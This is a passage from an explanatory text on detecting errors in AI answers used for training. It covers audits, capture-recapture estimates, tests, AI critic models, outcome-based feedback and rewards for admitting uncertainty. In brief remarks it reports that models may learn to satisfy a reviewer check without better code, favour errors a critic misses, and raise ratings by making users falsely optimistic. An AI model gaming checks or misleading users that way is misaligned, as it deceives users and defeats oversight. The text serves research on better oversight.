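If the experts recognise 75% of errors ($s = 0.75$) and never mark a right answer as wrong ($f = 0$), a reported error rate of 6% means a true rate of 8%. If they also mark 2% of right answers as wrong ($f = 0.02$), the true rate is about 5.5%. A developer can estimate $s$ by planting answers with known errors in the audit, and $f$ by including answers known to be right. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to recognise as the real ones.

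The experts also need all the relevant material. An expert who sees the shop owner's program but not the orders file cannot know that the times are in UTC. Careful review is also slow. In an OpenAI experiment described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took about 50 minutes to review one answer. At that pace, auditing 400 programs would take more than 300 hours.

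OpenAI's published chart of factual errors in ChatGPT traffic, discussed earlier, follows the same principle as a random audit.

### Estimating what two checkers both missed

Two experts who check the same answers independently can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose the first finds 60 errors, the second finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second expert found 30 of the first expert's 60, which suggests that the second expert finds about half of all errors. If 50 errors are half of the total, there are 100:

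$$\hat N = \frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100$$

Together the experts found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so about 20 escaped both of them.

Biologists use this method to count animals. Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord (Webster and Kemp, 2012, *Estimating Omissions from Searches*), and Lincoln reinvented it in 1930 to count waterfowl. The developer has to record which errors each expert found, because the two totals don't show how many they both found. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes a method for inspectors who kept only totals, but says the estimate should be more precise when the overlap is known.

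The calculation assumes that the second expert is equally likely to find an error whether or not the first expert found it. Usually the second expert is more likely to find the errors that the first found, because the same errors are conspicuous to everybody. Suppose each expert recognises 80% of 100 conspicuous errors and 5% of 100 subtle ones. Each finds 85 errors, and about 64 are on both lists, nearly all of them conspicuous. The formula gives 85 × 85 / 64, or about 113 errors, but there are 200.

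Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the two experts find a particular error, with bars for their averages over all $N$ errors. With many errors, the estimate comes out at approximately

$$\hat N \approx N \cdot \frac{\bar p_1\,\bar p_2}{\bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \operatorname{Cov}(p_1,p_2)}$$

The covariance is positive when the same errors tend to be easy for both experts to find, which makes the estimate too low. It can also be negative, which makes the estimate too high. For example, a programmer and an accountant might find such different errors in the shop owner's program that their lists barely overlap. Errors that neither expert can recognise don't affect the counts, so the estimate would be the same if there were a thousand more of them. Webster and Kemp found that some widely used versions of the estimate are often too small even without this problem.

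Researchers can measure shared blind spots by planting errors, because they then know the true total. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The eleven systems in the published ranking all missed the same seven. If they had missed errors independently, the chance that all eleven would miss a particular error would be about 1 in 6,500.

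All seven errors were omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Users also have trouble noticing what an answer leaves out, so adding AI reviewers to user feedback may do little to catch omissions. Running the same model three times did not uncover additional errors, but adding a different model usually did.

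### Automatic checks and what they leave unchecked

A program can check some answers without anyone having to judge them. For example, a test that runs the shop owner's program on an order from the last evening of January would expose the time-zone error. The information comes from the person who wrote the test and knew the right result.

Tests cover only what their writers thought of. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software problems, each with tests used to judge whether a patch (a proposed code change) solves it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the original tests with a strengthened set released by other researchers. Of 14,446 patches that passed the original tests, 2,682 (18.6%) failed the stronger ones.

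Stronger tests can also be too strict. These tests are based on the official fix for each problem, so they may check for details that the problem description never mentioned. Shen and colleagues used a language model to examine 52 of the 55 patches they counted as wrong. The model classified the tested behaviour as clearly required by the description in only 6 cases and as not required in 32.

A formal proof covers every possible input, but only for the property that someone wrote down. A program proved to average orders correctly by UTC month would still give the owner the wrong figures for January.

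For factual claims, the checker can look up the source. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how much this contributes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short reports on three companies' revenue, net income and operating margin, some with a planted error. The companies had filed the true figures after the collection of the model's training data, so it could not have remembered them. A tool let it look up one line of one company's statement at a time:

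| Lookups allowed | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The model caught every error in the lines it looked up, so it was limited only by the number of lookups. But when the error rate was 2%, it looked up nothing in three out of four cases, much like users who stop checking after a long run of good answers. Lookups also test only the claims that are in the report. Every figure can match its source even if the report leaves out a lawsuit that threatens the company.

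### AI critics for human reviewers

An *AI critic* is a language model that reads an answer and lists possible flaws, which a human reviewer then accepts or rejects. It can help even if it has no information that the reviewer lacks, because checking a claimed flaw is usually easier than finding it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to detect. Reviewers found the intended flaw in 27% of cases on their own and in 45% when they could see eight critiques by a model. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the reviewers' criticisms valid with assistance and 73% without, so the extra criticisms were about as reliable as the others.

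McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code when they trained a model called CriticGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one. They then ranked critiques of the altered programs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. The contractors could check the critiques against the bug descriptions, so they were less likely to reward a critique just because it sounded expert.

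CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The researchers attribute this mainly to the people writing shorter reviews, and secondarily to their not knowing particular Python libraries well enough. But CriticGPT also reported more bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false ones, so a developer has to decide how many false reports to accept in order to catch more real bugs. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

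In a rare test on answers that had drawn no objection, the same study ran OpenAI's critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When the critic flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

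The comparison exaggerates the benefit of reading a critique, because the 24% refers only to answers the critic had singled out. The result still shows that OpenAI was training on praise for seriously flawed answers, and that the critic could find some of them. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on the improved ratings produces a better model, and they warn that critics could introduce their own consistent biases.

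### Errors caught and false alarms in 2025 and 2026

Newer critics work on longer and more realistic material. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for published AI research. It flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. The checker also found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted.

Yang and colleagues traced confirmed bugs in 98 open-source software projects to the changes that introduced them. AI reviewers then examined each change without being told that it contained a bug. The best one, Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. The original human reviewers had missed about half of the bugs, which were discovered only after the project adopted the change. Claude found 64.2% of these, which is direct evidence that AI review can find errors that people have missed.

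Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 accept or reject 90 patches that had passed the original SWE-bench tests. At its high effort setting, the model accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones.

| Study | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *To Err Is Human* | 60% of planted mistakes | 17% of flags were wrong |
| Litvak, best system | 71% of planted errors | Not measured |
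| Yang and colleagues, best system | 71.9% of known bugs | Not measured |
| Shen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 at high effort | 55% of wrong patches | 6% of correct patches rejected |

Litvak's test has no penalty for false alarms, so a reviewer that criticised every line would do well on it. The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, and nobody checked whether the additional comments were right. Yang and colleagues limited the advantage of making more comments by counting only the first five.

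Some kinds of criticism are much less reliable than others. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) had AI systems review clean copies of astrophysics and machine-learning papers. A panel judged 3% of the leading systems' general criticisms clearly false, compared with 30% of their criticisms of the mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers. A developer could have a specialist check every criticism of the mathematics and spend less time on the others.

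False alarms matter more when errors are rare. Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a critic performs as Opus 5.5 did. It would flag about 33 of the wrong answers and 54 of the right ones, so experts would have to read 87 answers to find 33 errors. In a random sample, they would have to read about 550 to find as many. The critic would still miss about 27 errors, and to learn about those, the developer would have to audit a random sample of the unflagged answers.

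The same problem can distort tests of the critics. If researchers recheck only the cases where a critic disagrees with the official label, every change favours the critic, and mistakes shared by the critic and the label stay hidden. Shen and colleagues therefore rechecked all 90 labels. They relabelled eight patches from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. Two of the three authors work for a company that makes an AI review tool, but their conclusion that none of the settings they tested is a strong safeguard does little to promote it.

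### When critics help and when they don't

Critics are most useful when the evidence is available but tedious to examine. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One scientist said that only one reviewer, an AI, had questioned a contradiction in a paper. The abstract claimed that a device had no protective coating, but a figure caption named one.

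AI reviewers do worse when the evidence of a bug lies outside the change they are reviewing. Yang and colleagues found that the odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the change itself as for bugs that required knowledge of the rest of the project. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on one company's private code, where fewer bugs were visible in the change. Some AI reviewers also trusted misleading comments in the code, so a reassuring message such as "All times converted" might mislead the critic as well as the shop owner.

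Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. In some low-effort reviews it did no reasoning before giving a verdict, and it accepted the patch every time. Most of the improvement at high effort came from patches that may not have had a real fault, so it is unclear how much more effort helps with real errors. Repeating 20 reviews at high effort changed none of the verdicts.

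Many of these tests do not measure whether a critic helps people. Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and the best AI reviewer together would have found 82.1% of the bugs, but they got this figure by combining what each had found separately. They also cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The experts found more minor issues but no more severe ones, and they saved no time. The AI reviews had redirected their attention, so a critic that lists trivial flaws can distract a reviewer from a serious one.

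It may be better for people and an AI to divide the work of checking than for both to check everything. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking system in which people rate the statements that the AI is less confident about. The AI was less accurate than the human raters on these statements, so its verdicts might mislead them, though its quotations from websites might still help. The method depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong, because nobody rechecks the statements it is confident about.

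*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems produce code faster than people can thoroughly check it. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz reports that OpenAI's AI reviewer examines every internal pull request (a proposed change to shared code) and that 80% of reactions to the reviewer are positive. This figure measures approval, so it can't show how many bugs the reviewer misses. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much and that models may learn to satisfy the check without writing better code.

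Training a model to score well with an AI critic would remove the errors that the critic detects and leave, or even favour, the ones it misses. Williams and colleagues found the same problem with their filter. AI critics can also undervalue good corrections, just as LLM judges often missed fixes that a user's complaint had made possible.

### Feedback after the consequences are known

Some errors become obvious once people act on an answer. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, people whose chatbot was trained on ratings given after the outcome regretted their decisions much less often than people whose chatbot was trained on immediate ratings.

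An immediate rating reflects what the user expects to happen, so the model can raise it by making the user more optimistic. Suppose a television with 8K resolution is worth 1 to a shopper and one without it is worth −1. If the chatbot makes the shopper 90% sure that a television has 8K, the shopper values the purchase at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the television lacks 8K, the purchase is actually worth −1. When the rating is based on the outcome instead, a false promise no longer raises it.

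Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer from bad advice for training would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore used simulated shoppers, and had a language model work out the consequence of each decision before the shoppers compared conversations.

The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing a course. In simulated tests of all three, immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered the real value of users' decisions, while delayed feedback raised the real value. Training with delayed feedback on shopping also improved results on a separate set of hallucination tests, where the model scored 0.50 on average, compared with 0.44 for the untrained model.

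Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can help even if they are sometimes wrong, provided the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot then gains nothing by misleading the user. But the simulation can reveal an error only if it contains the relevant fact. In the shopping task, the researchers had a table of every product's features, but a simulation of the shop owner's accounts would show misplaced orders only if somebody had specified that the file was in UTC.

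Real outcomes have the opposite problem. They can reveal facts that the developer doesn't know, but the user may never learn of them. In the experiment with real people, shoppers who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so a shopper whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of buying a good television would have had no reason to complain. Outside the laboratory, people rarely find out how the option they rejected would have turned out. A security hole may go unexploited for years, and a patient who recovers slowly may not suspect that the advice was to blame.

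Other harms fall on people other than the user. If a landlord follows biased advice and turns down a good tenant, the landlord may remain satisfied, and the tenant will never see the conversation. Even when someone discovers the damage, they may not trace it to the AI's answer. The shop owner's accountant could spot the discrepancy in March without knowing that an AI wrote the program, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

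### Rewards for admitting uncertainty

A model sometimes has information about its own reliability that the user lacks. If the assistant had added "I assumed the order times are in California time", the owner could have checked the file's label. Training on approval can discourage such remarks, as in the earlier tax date example.

One remedy is to give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and $-k$ for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability $c$, answering is better than abstaining when

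$$c - k(1-c) > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad c > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of $k = 3$, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If it has a 20% chance of guessing a tax date correctly, it should say it doesn't know. The penalty shouldn't be set too high, because at $k = 9$ the model would also withhold answers that are 85% likely to be right.

The model could instead state a probability $q$ that its answer is right, and lose points according to the squared distance from the truth. The expected loss is

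$$c(1-q)^2 + (1-c)q^2$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2(q-c)$, so the loss is smallest when $q = c$, which means the model's stated probability equals its true chance of being right. For the tax date, a stated probability of 20% gives an average loss of 0.16 points, and 90% gives 0.65.

Both schemes require somebody to know which answers are right. Suppose the developer counts an answer as wrong only when a user complains, and users notice 10% of the wrong dates. The guesses then appear to be right 92% of the time, so the second scheme would train the model to claim 92% confidence in its answers, when 92% is only the chance that no user complains. Under the first scheme, the average guess would score 0.92 − 3 × 0.08 = 0.68, well above the 0 for admitting that it doesn't know.

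The developer therefore has to use questions with known answers, or answers that experts have audited. Training on these may also teach the model to admit uncertainty on other questions, but only where it can suspect an error. If the model confidently believes that the shop's software records local time, rewarding honesty won't lead it to warn the user.

### Giving user ratings less weight

The developer can also rely less on users' ratings in areas where users are poor judges. The detection rate $d$ shows how much an approval is worth as evidence. If users approve of every right answer and of a share $1-d$ of wrong ones, each approval multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

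$$\frac{1}{1-d}$$

Suppose 90% of answers are right. If users notice 80% of errors, an approved answer is right 97.8% of the time. If they notice only 5%, it is right 90.5% of the time, so the developer learns almost nothing from the approval. An audit can measure how often users notice errors in each type of question, so the developer can give more weight to a user's thanks for a working column name than for a monthly average.

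The few shop owners who complain about a time-zone error may be right, so the developer can have somebody check the complaints and ignore the thanks, instead of reducing the weight of both equally.

Giving user ratings less weight removes a misleading incentive but adds no information. If the developer has no test, source or expert to replace them, the reward becomes a weaker measure of whether the answer is right. A penalty for agreeing with users has the same limitation, since the developer must know which of the users' beliefs are false. Users remain the best judges of some qualities, such as whether an explanation is clear to them or a layout is convenient.
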